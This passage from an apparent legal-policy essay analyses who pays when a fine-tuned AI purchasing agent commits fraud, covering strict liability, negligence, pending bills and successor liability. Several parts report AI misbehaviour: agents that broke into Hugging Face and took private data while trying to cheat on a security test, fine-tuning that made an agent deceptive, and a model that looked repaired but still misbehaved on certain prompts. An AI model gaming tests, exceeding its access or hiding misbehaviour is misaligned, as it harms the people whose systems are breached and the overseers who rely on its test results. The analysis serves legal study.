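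*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an older version of the idea. Roman law made a master liable for a slave's business dealings in proportion to the authority the master had granted. A master who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt. If the slave was managing a fund the master had set aside, called a *peculium*, the master owed no more than the fund's value. Roman traders, however, chose to deal with the slave and could ask about the fund first. The victim of Cedar's agent had no such choice and never accepted the limit that Cedar's $1 million sets.

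The rule works badly when the instruction was innocent. Cedar's customer asked for supplies and could neither see nor test Birch's fine-tuning. At least 88 of every 100 frauds in the expert's test would not have happened without that fine-tuning. Hennis himself leaves part of the loss with the developer. In his example, a sales team gives an agent permission to change customer records and asks it to merge duplicates, and the agent merges two records that were not duplicates. He holds the developer responsible for any fault in the merging logic, and the team responsible for granting access without a review.

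### Making the original developer pay without fault

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that American courts could apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting and other activities that stay dangerous however careful people are. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he presents this as a way to govern AI without new legislation, since a developer's liability would grow with the danger it creates. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. He reasons that no developer could pay for the worst disasters afterwards, so the law has to discourage them through smaller cases.

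In a negligence case, a court would probably ask whether the company used well-established safety techniques, according to an essay published by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI. It would be unlikely to ask whether anyone should have built such a system at all, given how little people know about controlling it. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm even if it wasn't negligent, so it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including not releasing a model.

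Some politicians also favour holding developers liable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, arguing against new rules, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a new statute. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on 7 October that her draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care.

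Under a strict-liability statute, the outcome for a modified model depends on who counts as a developer. If the definition includes Birch, the victim can recover from Birch without proving carelessness. If it includes only Aster, Aster automatically owes the whole loss despite having only 10% of the fault, while the victim still has to prove that Birch, with 40%, was careless. The statute therefore needs a definition that includes modifiers and a right for one liable company to recover from the others.

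The best objection to holding Aster liable is that it had little control over the finished agent. Aster's own model committed 2 frauds per 1,000 test runs, against 100 for the agent, and Aster cannot inspect, price or withdraw what strangers build from its files. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, answers part of this objection by limiting its proposed strict liability to disasters. Under its model legislation, a developer that releases weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any derivative. The rule would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to harm such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Aster used about 3% of that computing and the fraud cost less than 1% of that sum, so the victim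 would still depend on other law.

### Making each company pay for its own carelessness

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. One of his reasons is flexibility, because the same model may write software and place orders, and courts can ask what reasonable care requires in each use. He also argues that negligence is more sensitive to benefits that a developer creates but does not collect. A company that releases its model weights for free may help thousands of strangers. Strict liability would make it pay for the harm those strangers cause and give it no credit for the good they do, whereas a court judging reasonable care can weigh both.

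Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose a compatible rule in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Many legal wrongs, including fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer intended. If AI agents have no intentions, a company could avoid liability for these wrongs by giving the job to one. Ayres and Balkin would judge the agent's conduct by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person in its place would have done, and hold the people who design and use it responsible for reducing the risk. Under this rule, Cedar could not defend the orders against a fraud claim by arguing that nobody meant to deceive.

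The victim of the fraudulent orders would have difficulty suing for negligence, because American courts generally refuse to compensate strangers for carelessness that caused only financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. Placing fraudulent orders fits that description well. Under his proposed malfunction rule, a victim could also get the case before a jury by showing that the model's conduct closely resembled a crime or an intentional wrong, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

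The malfunction rule is easier to apply when one company built and ran the agent. With a chain of companies, the orders prove that something went wrong but don't show where in the chain. The victim would still need a comparison test like the one described earlier, or a rule that required each company to explain its own part.

Negligence liability can also discourage companies from looking for faults, a danger Ramakrishnan raises about tort liability generally. If Birch compares the two models, finds the fraud rate has risen from 2 to 40 per 1,000 and sells the agent anyway, its own report will be the victim's best evidence. A company that never ran the test can say it did not know, although a court may find that it should have. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law needs to be supported by regulation before harm occurs, with government or independent experts checking that developers investigate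 their models properly.

### Tracing responsibility through a causal graph

Mukherjee and Chang focus more on how a court can find human fault behind an agent's choices than on which company should pay. They describe a user who asks an AI system, CreatorBot, for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software. The user made a lawful general request, and the developer says it supplied a general-purpose tool.

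Their method starts with three things an expert can observe about the system. How it pursues goals stands in for intent, its ability to predict consequences stands in for foresight, and its safeguards stand in for the standard of care. The court then adds these observations to a graph of the people, companies and AI systems involved, with arrows showing who influenced what, and follows the arrows back to the human choices behind the harm. They apply the method to five kinds of dispute, including an autonomous vehicle collision and algorithmic price-fixing.

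In the graph for the purchasing case, arrows would run from Aster's weights through Birch's fine-tuning to the copy. Other arrows would lead to the copy from Cedar's instructions, the missing spending limit and the customer's request. The copy's pursuit of low prices would trace back to whoever trained or told it to pursue them, and the missing limit would trace back to Cedar. The graph has an advantage over rules based on job titles because it can include anyone. If Birch had bought its training data from a supplier that knew the data contained examples of cheating, the supplier would have its own arrow.

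But the arrows have no percentages, so a graph would not divide the 50 frauds in every 100 that appeared only when Birch's weights and Cedar's settings were combined. The graph is also only as complete as the records. A court would do best to use it to find the responsible parties and explain their shares to a jury, and then apply one of the payment rules in the table to decide who bears Cedar's unpaid $2 million, because the graph does not show that.

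### What American law already provides

Under American negligence law, a defendant can escape liability if a later event that it could not reasonably have foreseen becomes the main cause of the harm. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause. A foreseeable later act usually does not relieve the defendant of liability, especially if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock may be liable for a burglary, even though the burglar chose to commit it.

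Aster would argue that Birch's retraining and Cedar's settings were superseding causes. The victim would reply that Aster published the weights so that people could retrain them, and that research on emergent misalignment had already shown that narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly dishonest. This reply is stronger for recent models, because foreseeability depends on what a reasonable developer knew at release. Birch has a weaker argument that Cedar's settings were a superseding cause, since any seller of a purchasing agent should expect some customers to set the spending limit too high or leave it out.

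States differ on who bears an insolvent defendant's share. California limits joint and several liability for losses such as pain and suffering but keeps it for economic losses. The victim's entire claim is for economic losses, so the victim could collect all $6 million. In Texas, a defendant is generally liable for the others' shares only if it is more than 50% responsible. Cedar is exactly 50% responsible, so each company would pay only its own share and the victim would receive $4 million. The victim would receive the same amount in Florida, which has abolished joint and several liability in most negligence cases.

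California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it applies to Aster, Birch, Cedar and the customer, regardless of how large any modification was. The law does not itself make anyone liable, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame one another. Birch could still argue, for example, that Cedar should have capped the orders.

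Criminal law leaves a larger gap because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told an agent to break in. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, yet nobody would be liable under current law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more optimistic about civil claims. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state tort law and the FTC's powers over unfair and deceptive practices could both be used to hold AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The two views are compatible, because a civil court can award damages for carelessness without finding that anyone intended the harm.

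### What the new bills would do with a modified model

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the hacking statute in two main ways. An operator would face criminal and civil liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would face both if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and it failed to take reasonable measures against hacking. Federal and state prosecutors could bring cases.

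Just before the announcement, *Roll Call* reported that Hawley planned to make developers liable for reckless design, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. It is much easier to prove that a developer should have known about a risk. That standard could cover a company that fine-tuned a model for programming and never tested whether the new version could break into other computers.

The terms listed by 葉 include operators and developers but no separate category for modifiers. Birch would have to count as the agent's developer, which is a natural reading because it built and sold the agent. Aster developed the model but not the agent, so its position is less clear. Either way, the bill would probably not help this victim, because a fraudulent order is not hacking unless the agent also entered the supplier's system without permission.

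The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill on product liability for AI, counts anyone who substantially modifies an AI product as a developer. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent. If the court granted Cedar's request, Cedar would leave the case despite bearing half the fault, because Birch is solvent. The rule spares small businesses the cost of a lawsuit over someone else's defect, but it rewards a careless deployer for buying from a solvent supplier.

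According to a summary from Senator Blackburn's office, another draft would let the federal government, states and private parties sue developers for defective AI. A deployer that substantially modified or deliberately misused a system "could also be held liable". The word "also" suggests that the modifier would join the original developer as a defendant instead of replacing it.

The most detailed treatment is a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It would treat the original developer as the manufacturer unless the developer proved that someone else's substantial alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning and writing instructions would not count as substantial alteration, nor would any modification that the developer knew, or should have known, releasing the model would enable. Because developers publish weights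 to enable modification, this last exclusion would leave open-weight developers with almost no defence.

The model bill would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, each to the extent that its conduct was a legal cause of the harm. A court would then divide the loss among them according to causal contribution, access to information about the model's risks and closeness to the harm. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for resale, as Birch did, counts as a distributor. Anyone who uses the model, even for their own purposes, counts as a deployer, so a customer whose careless instructions contributed to a fraud could face a claim for the whole loss. That seems harsh on a small factory that only rented the agent.

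Aster might fall under the model bill despite its modest computing budget. The definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who trains with more than 10^26 operations or develops a frontier model, which is defined by what it can do. Aster would qualify if its model could cause death or serious disruption when operating without human control.

| Text | Status | Treatment of modified models |
|---|---|---|
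| California AB 316 | In force | Bars the autonomy defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Reported terms name operators and developers only |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced 2025 | A substantial modifier counts as a developer |
| Blackburn draft | Draft | A deployer that substantially modifies may also be liable |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Model bill | The original developer stays liable unless it proves a substantial alteration caused the harm |

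The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as introduced in February, would shield developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Victims would then bear any losses that the modifier and deployer could not pay, and developers would gain little from being more careful than their published protocols required.

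### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, described earlier, is a real case for testing these rules. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, says that the agents were trying to cheat on a security test. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, puts their number at about 1,000, and 葉 at about 1,200. According to Ritti (2026), in *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct*, private code and data were downloaded without authorisation, and some of this material was staged in public.

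The payment rules give nearly the same result here because OpenAI trained the model, ran the agents and gave them their task. OpenAI would have to pay whether the rule charged the deployer, the instructing user or the original developer, and it could probably do so. A causal graph might distinguish the team that designed the confinement from the team that ran the test, but both worked for OpenAI.

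Ferguson's account of agents as tools fits the breach only loosely. The agents had a task, but the break-in surprised the people who had set it, and the audit trail can hardly be read as an instruction to attack Hugging Face. His rule still identifies the right defendant if it holds people responsible for the foreseeable ways a tool may carry out a task, which is close to ordinary negligence.

To prove negligence, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI had confined the agents carelessly, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would help because it covers conduct that would be criminal in a human, and breaking into a company's computers plainly would be. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness. In a California court, Assembly Bill 316 would stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents had acted autonomously, although the company could still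 dispute whether the break-in was foreseeable. Copyright claims over the downloaded code would be harder to prove. Mukherjee and Chang explain that direct infringement requires a volitional act of copying, and a human's general instruction may be too remote from what the agents copied.

The Hawley–Murphy bill seems designed for this situation. OpenAI was testing its agents on security tasks, so it could hardly claim not to know that they might be able to hack. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. Ohm would go further. LaCasse reports that he suggested amending the hacking statute so that consumers could sue developers and deployers over an agent's attack, with strict liability for attacks that cause death or serious injury.

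The breach therefore tests whether the law can deal with harm that no human intended, but it offers little guidance on how to divide a loss. Suppose instead that a small security firm had run the same attack with an open-weight model that a second company had fine-tuned to find software flaws. If only deployers were liable, Hugging Face could recover little from the firm. To recover more, it would need a rule that also made the modifier or the original developer liable.

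Another incident shows the limits of blaming the instructing user. According to 葉, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos told the same Senate hearing that an AI model had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network, where the attacker tried to launch more than 2,800 login attempts. The attacker deserves the blame, but criminals are often abroad, unidentified or penniless. If only the instructing user had to pay, such a facility would in practice bear its own loss.

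### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can divide these losses differently among themselves by contract. In an indemnity, one company promises to repay another's losses, while a disclaimer limits what a customer can claim from its supplier. Neither normally binds the victim, who did not sign the contract. The victim can still collect under the legal rule, and the contract then determines who ultimately pays.

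Suppose Birch's contract requires Cedar to indemnify it for all claims arising from use of the agent. The victim collects from Birch, and Birch demands repayment from Cedar. Cedar has only $1 million, so Birch can recover at most that much, and nothing if the victim has already taken Cedar's money. An indemnity from a poor company therefore leaves the richer company with any loss the poorer one cannot repay.

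Disclaimers in the other direction can be more valuable. Common open licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT disclaim warranties and liability for damage. If the victim collects everything from Birch, Birch will want Aster to contribute its $1 million share. If a court reads Aster's licence as ruling out that claim, Aster would pay nothing and Birch would pay $5 million. A court could instead hold that the right to contribution comes from the two companies' shared duty to the victim, which the licence does not affect.

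The Future of Life Institute objects that large developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. Its product liability bill would void any promise to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the bill. The AI LEAD Act also contains a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". But voiding every such term would remove a useful incentive. Cedar could have prevented this fraud with a spending limit, and a promise to cover losses from missing limits would give it a good reason to set one, as long as it had money or insurance behind the promise. A more selective rule would enforce an indemnity only for risks that the company making the promise controls, and only up to the amount it can show it can pay.

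### Whether upstream liability discourages open-weight release

Any rule that makes Aster liable raises the cost of publishing weights. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, sells closed models, thinks open models are more likely to have the opposite effect. Even without a ban, liability could discourage developers from releasing weights. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability, which has seldom been applied to software developers, could bring the industry's growth to a dramatic halt.

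The size of the threat depends on the payment rule. Suppose a developer's models had about 150,000 derivatives, roughly as many as Qwen's, and one in 10,000 caused a loss like the victim's each year. For those 15 losses, the developer would pay about $9 million a year if it owed only a 10% share and about $90 million under strict liability without recovery from the others. With recovery, it would pay about $39 million, assuming the same facts as the purchasing case. After release, a developer that gives its weights away cannot spread such costs over its customers, watch for misuse or cut off an account, as a company that sells access to a closed model can.

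This doesn't justify complete immunity, because developers can take some precautions before release. A developer could fine-tune its own model on harmful data, as Domingues and colleagues did with eight open-weight models, and warn users or delay the release if the model proved fragile. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would have courts consider whether the developer tested how easily fine-tuning removes the model's safeguards. Failing to run such a test is careless, and Aster can fairly be held responsible for it even if it knows nothing about Birch.

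Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard would place less liability on open-weight developers. Their framework, which Farrar describes, borrows categories from medieval English law on animals. A widely copied open model that poses little risk resembles a fox, which nobody owns and most people tolerate. The model's creator would be liable only for intentionally sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. The comparison is less helpful once someone turns the model into a product. Birch's agent, for example, has an owner and is not low-risk, since it committed 40 frauds per 1,000 runs.

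A mixed rule would protect both the victim and open release. Companies that sell or run an agent would be jointly and severally liable, while a developer that only published the weights would pay no more than its own share of the fault. In the purchasing case, Aster would pay $0.6 million, Cedar $1 million and Birch the remaining $4.4 million. The victim would recover the full loss, and Birch, which chose Cedar as a customer and could have built in a spending limit, would cover Cedar's unpaid share. The rule would fail if the modifier were a hobbyist with no assets. The victim would then receive at most $1.6 million, unless the law had required someone to insure the agent before it ran.

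## When the business that ran the agent is sold: rules on successors

Before the sale, the victim could have collected $1 million from Cedar. Once Cedar has sold its business to Dogwood and dissolved, whether Dogwood owes that money is a question of successor liability, the legal responsibility of a company that takes over a business for the previous owner's wrongs.

Whether Dogwood inherits Cedar's liability matters more in some states than in others. In Florida, where each company usually pays only its own share, the victim would have to collect Cedar's $3 million from Dogwood. In California, Aster or Birch might have to pay the full amount and would then have reason to pursue Dogwood for Cedar's half. Frauds that the copies commit after the sale don't require a successor rule, because Dogwood now runs the copies and is itself a deployer.

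### The general rule and its four exceptions

A company that merges with another takes on its debts, but one that only buys another's assets, such as its machines, trade name or customer list, ordinarily does not. The US Supreme Court recognised this rule in 1890, according to Reed Smith, a law firm. The rule lets businesses change hands without the buyer investigating every old debt. It is fair to creditors only if the seller gets a proper price, since the money then replaces the assets. Cedar's price was $800,000 too low, and its creditors lost the difference.

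A company that buys another's assets does not usually take on its liabilities. In *Ray v. Alad Corp* (1977), the California Supreme Court listed the four usual exceptions: the buyer agreed to take on the seller's liabilities, the sale amounts to a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the purpose of the sale was to escape the seller's debts.

The sale contract usually settles whether the buyer agreed to take on the seller's liabilities. In *Ray*, the buyer of a ladder business had promised only to pay for materials on order and fill unfinished customer orders, so it had not taken on injury claims. A buyer's conduct can also imply agreement, and this can happen by accident more easily when the buyer uses an agent. A copy that still has Cedar's memory of the dispute might write to the victim offering a refund in Dogwood's name. Dogwood would struggle to disown the message,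 although one offer is weak evidence that it accepted all of Cedar's debts.

Lawyers call a sale that has the effect of a merger a de facto merger. The Michigan Supreme Court, in *Turner v. Bituminous Casualty Co* (1976), repeated the usual four signs:

- the business carries on with the same managers, staff, premises and operations;
- the buyer pays in its own shares, so the seller's owners become part-owners of the buyer;
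- the seller winds up as soon as it can;
- the buyer takes on the debts it must pay to keep the business running.

Dogwood paid cash, so Cedar's owners have no stake in Dogwood and this exception probably doesn't apply, however closely the new business resembles the old one.

Mere continuation is more promising for the victim. California courts have applied it only where the buyer paid too little to meet the claims of the seller's unsecured creditors, or where the two companies shared officers, directors or shareholders, or both. Dogwood paid a fifth of what the business was worth, so the price alone might be enough in California, even if Dogwood and Cedar had no officers, directors or shareholders in common.

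New York courts use a longer list. Reed Smith takes it from *Avamer 57 Fee LLC v. Hunter Boot USA LLC* (2025), in which a landlord pursued two companies that had bought a tenant's assets. The court considered whether:

- substantially all the assets had moved;
- the seller had in effect ceased to exist;
- the buyer used the same or nearly the same name;
- the buyer kept the same officers, directors or employees;
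- the buyer carried on the same business.

Dogwood bought Cedar's only asset, Cedar has dissolved, and the copies still buy supplies for the same customers. The evidence about names and people could support either side. Cedar may have had very few employees, because the 400 copies did the work. A court that counts only human staff would then find little continuity, even though the customers notice no change. It would be more sensible to count the copies and their memories as part of what the buyer kept.

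To apply the fraud exception, a court would look at the price, the timing, and what Cedar and Dogwood knew about the orders. The same facts may let the victim ask a court to undo the sale. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Foster v. Cone-Blanchard Machine Co* (1999), Michigan has a related exception for sales that lacked some element of a good-faith purchase, or that brought in no payment and left creditors with nothing.

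### Two wider theories, and why most courts refuse them

In the 1970s two courts, one of them in Michigan, went further to help people injured by products whose makers had gone out of business. In the Michigan case, Charles Turner had lost both hands after an accident with a power press in 1969. The press's maker, Sheridan, had sold its business five years earlier for $6.38 million in cash, changed its name and dissolved. The buyer continued the business under the Sheridan name. The court held that a buyer may be liable if the transaction as a whole shows a basic continuity of the enterprise.

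The court's main reason was that the form of the sale makes no difference to the injured person, who can sue only the buyer once the seller is gone. It makes little difference to the buyer either, since an injury claim costs the same whether the buyer paid in cash or in shares. The court added that the general rule had grown out of disputes about creditors, taxes and shareholders, and that injuries from products raise different problems. As *Foster* later summarised the test, the plaintiff must show that the business continued, the seller promptly wound up, and the buyer took on the ordinary debts needed to keep operating. A court also considers whether the buyer presented itself as the same company.

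In *Ray*, a worker fell from a ladder whose maker had sold its plant, name and goodwill for just over $207,000 and then dissolved. The buyer kept the factory staff, designs and sales representatives, and did not tell customers about the change of owner. None of the four exceptions applied, so the California court made a new rule that a company which buys a manufacturing business and continues its product line is strictly liable for defects in units the earlier owner made. The court reasoned that the sale and dissolution had all but destroyed the worker's claim against the maker, and that the buyer knew enough to estimate the risk and could spread the cost over its customers. It added that the buyer was profiting from a reputation the maker could not have enjoyed without being liable for its ladders.

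Most states have not followed either court. Campbell (2017), in *Product Line Liability Just Doesn't Fly*, counted seven states with the product-line rule and five with some version of continuity of enterprise, though his table adds Alaska to the five. Campbell is a trial lawyer who wrote this for a defence counsel journal, but court decisions support his general picture. For example, the Colorado Court of Appeals (1992) rejected both theories.

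The New York Court of Appeals, in *Semenetz v Sherling & Walden, Inc* (2006), gave the fullest reasons for not holding the buyer liable. A boy had lost parts of several fingers in a sawmill, and the sawmill's maker had then sold most of its assets for $300,000. The court reasoned that the loss of a remedy against the seller does not explain why the buyer should provide one. Small manufacturers often cannot get insurance for products that another company made. A buyer that has already paid for the seller's goodwill would pay twice if it were also liable, and it did nothing to create the risk. The court also feared that small businesses would have to close because nobody would dare to buy them.

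The argument about paying twice holds only for sales made before a court announces the rule, because later buyers can offer less. A buyer that sees a one-in-ten chance of a $3 million claim over the earlier owner's conduct would offer $700,000 for a $1 million business, so the seller would bear the cost of its own risk. Dogwood is in a poor position to make the argument in any case, because its $800,000 discount is what a buyer would demand if it saw about a 27% chance of having to pay Cedar's $3 million share.

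The worry about small buyers is more serious. If Dogwood had to pay that share, it would have spent $3.2 million on a business worth $1 million. But closing an agent business destroys less than closing a factory, because Birch can still supply the weights to someone else.

Neither theory helps this victim, because fraudulent orders that cause only financial loss fall outside both. In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), the California Court of Appeal refused to extend the product-line rule to negligence. The owner of apartments damaged by a landslide had sued a company that bought the assets of one of the engineering firms that had certified the site. Warner Norcross & Judd's *COA says that the mere continuation exception to a successor corporation’s non-liability* (2016) reports that a Michigan appeals court treated continuity of enterprise as a rule for product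 injuries and left the ordinary mere-continuation exception unchanged.

The theories might apply if one of Cedar's copies had ordered a dangerous product before the sale and the product had injured someone afterwards. Continuity of enterprise would then fit Dogwood fairly well in Michigan. The product-line rule would still be an awkward fit, because Cedar ran an agent that Birch had made. That rule would better suit a company that bought Birch's business and kept selling the agent.

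### When the seller can keep what it sells

These tests developed in cases about presses, ladders and sawmills. Once the ladder company had sold its plant, it could no longer make ladders. But Cedar could sell Dogwood the weights and the agents' memories and still run the same 400 copies the next day, and it could sell the same files to ten buyers.

Three of the usual tests for successor liability work poorly when the seller keeps the agent and the buyer gets a copy. Whether substantially all the assets moved means little, because the buyer can receive everything while the seller loses nothing. Continuity of operations is too easy to show, since anyone who obtains Birch's weights can run the same purchasing agent without having dealt with Cedar. A low price is hard to interpret, because a copy may be legitimately cheap when the seller keeps the original. The important question for creditors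 is how much the seller gave up.

Tests that depend on the seller's disappearance make sense, but they protect the buyer if the seller stays in business. In *Foster*, a worker injured by a machine sued Cone-Blanchard, the latest owner of the product line. An earlier owner was still active and had paid her $500,000 in a settlement, so the Michigan Supreme Court held that she could not use continuity of enterprise against Cone-Blanchard. The court suggested that the result might differ if the earlier owner survived only as a shell or without enough money. That qualification matters for agents because, without it, a deployer could keep its files, go on trading with an empty bank account and so protect whoever bought the profitable part of its business.

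The table applies each test to the actual sale and to a hypothetical one in which Cedar kept the files and went on trading.

| Test | Facts that decide it | Dogwood | If Cedar had kept the files and traded on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Sale contract, later promises | Depends on the contract | Works as before |
| De facto merger | Payment in shares, seller's winding up | Probably not liable, since it paid cash | Fails, since Cedar did not wind up |
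| Mere continuation | Price, shared owners or managers | May be liable, since it paid a fifth of the value | Hard to apply, since the price of a copy shows little |
| Fraud | Price, timing, knowledge | May be liable, depending on what it knew | Works, but creditors may have lost less |
| Continuity of enterprise | Same operations, seller gone | Not liable for a financial loss | Fails if Cedar can pay |
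| Product line | Same products, lost remedy | Not liable for negligence | Weak, since the victim can still sue Cedar |

When two companies divide a factory's equipment, a court can see what each received, but ten buyers of the same agent files would each have the complete agent. It would be unfair to make each of them liable for Cedar's whole debt just for having a copy. Customer contracts and the exclusive right to a trade name are better evidence of succession, because a seller cannot keep them after transferring them. Dogwood took Cedar's customers, which makes it a successor in a way that someone who only copied the weights is not.

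### Diamantis's proposal: successors should answer only for inherited flaws

Criminal law in the United States is harsher on successors. Mihailis Diamantis, in *Successor Identity*, explains that a company formed by merger or consolidation always inherits its predecessors' criminal liability, and that both halves of a company that splits probably do too. Buyers of assets mostly avoid this liability, because only some states make an exception for de facto mergers or continuations. Diamantis argues that a successor should be punished only if it inherits the organisational flaw that caused the crime.

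A jury would first identify the feature of the old company that caused or allowed the crime, such as a reckless sales culture or a gap in its checks. It would then decide whether the successor still has that feature. Diamantis gives the example of an invented bank, Fells Wargo, whose retail staff open false accounts because managers demand eight accounts per customer. The bank changes its name, forces out its chief executive and sells its wealth-management division. It remains liable because the new name and the chief executive's departure do not change its sales culture. The buyer of the wealth-management division is not liable if the sales culture never reached that division.

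The strongest argument for Diamantis's proposal is that it would reward a company for fixing the cause of a predecessor's crimes. Today the fix does not remove the company's liability, and investigating the crimes makes prosecutors more likely to learn of them. Diamantis also argues that punishing a reformed company hurts shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. Prosecutors already reward some disclosures, but at their own discretion. Reed Smith reports that in June 2025 one company received a non-prosecution agreement and forfeited $3.3 million after the private equity firm that had bought it disclosed the company's violations.

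Diamantis limits the proposal to punishment, such as fines, so it does not cover the victim's $6 million claim for compensation. The limit is sensible because an injured person needs the money whether or not the next owner has improved the business. The proposal could matter if a regulator fined Dogwood for Cedar's frauds or a court considered punitive damages.

**Applying it to a descendant.** In one respect the test suits AI models better than companies, because an expert can run the old and new agents on the same tasks, while nobody can rerun a company's old culture to see whether it still produces crime. In the comparison described earlier, Birch's model under Cedar's settings committed 100 frauds per 1,000 runs. If Dogwood kept Birch's weights but replaced Cedar's settings with plain ones, the rate would fall to 40. If it kept Cedar's settings but went back to Aster's original model,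 the rate would fall to 12.

Diamantis also suggests that liability could come in degrees. If a bank had three defects and fixed some of them, its penalty would fall in proportion to the number fixed. If Dogwood corrected either the weights or the settings, it would have fixed one of two defects and would pay half the fine. A fine based on the measured rate would be 40% of the original after a change of settings and 12% after a change of model. Measurement is the better guide here because counting defects gives the same discount to two changes with very different effects.

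The idea applies less well to copies. A company's flaw normally passes to one successor or a few, but every copy of Birch's weights has the same tendency to commit fraud, including copies held by people with no connection to Cedar. Sharing the flaw therefore cannot make someone a successor. A court would first have to find that one company had taken over the other's business, and only then use the flaw to decide whether to punish the successor.

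A recent civil case comes close to Diamantis's idea. K&L Gates' *Recent Appellate Opinion Offers Litigants Reason to Revisit the Application* (2025) describes *Little v. Hardie-Tyres Co.*, in which a Washington appeals court limited the product-line rule, holding that the buyer of a product line that once contained asbestos is liable only if its own version also contained asbestos. A Pennsylvania court reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 talcum powder case. Under the Washington rule, a company that bought Birch's business and retrained the agent before selling it again might escape claims over the old version. This would reward the company for fixing the agent but do nothing for people the old version had already injured, so Diamantis was right to keep compensation out of his proposal.

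An obvious objection to rewarding reform is that a company could commit a crime, keep the profit, reorganise and start again. Diamantis replies that a truly reformed company would no longer be disposed to repeat the crime, so it could do this at most once. He concedes that rewarding reform weakens the incentive to avoid the first crime.

His reply is less convincing for agents, because they are so easy to change. Dogwood could rename the agent, store its weights at lower precision so that the hash no longer matches, or fine-tune it until it passed a known test. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues showed that a model can look repaired on ordinary questions and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data. An expert should therefore test Dogwood's version under Cedar's original settings, on tasks that Dogwood has not seen.

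A company could also replace the model completely and keep the habit that caused the trouble. If Cedar's managers deploy every new agent without testing it or capping its spending, the next agent may fail in a different way. A jury should then look for the flaw in how the company chooses and supervises its agents. Dogwood would inherit that flaw if it kept the same managers or practices, even with entirely new weights.

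The proposal also makes trials longer and less predictable. Both sides would need experts on what caused the crime, and Diamantis accepts this in exchange for a more accurate rule. The problem may be smaller for agents, because a repeatable test can help establish the cause.

### How buyers of AI companies protect themselves

Buyers have started to ask about a model's history before they pay. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (2026), by three lawyers at Quarles & Brady, describes demands for a "pedigree log" of every dataset and fine-tuning weight. Some buyers negotiate a right to abandon the purchase if an audit cannot verify the model's lineage or finds a problem with its basic licences. The lawyers advise making verification a condition of closing. Buyers also seek warranties that the model cards are current and that the company follows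 a recognised risk framework.

The buyer's usual protections are indemnities, part of the price held by a third party, and insurance. The lawyers doubt that these are enough, because the buyer may lose the model itself. They cite the $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which also required Anthropic to destroy the infringing datasets. In the purchasing case, the usual protections would fail because Cedar's indemnity would be worthless after Cedar dissolved, and holding back the entire $200,000 price would cover only a fifteenth of its $3 million share.

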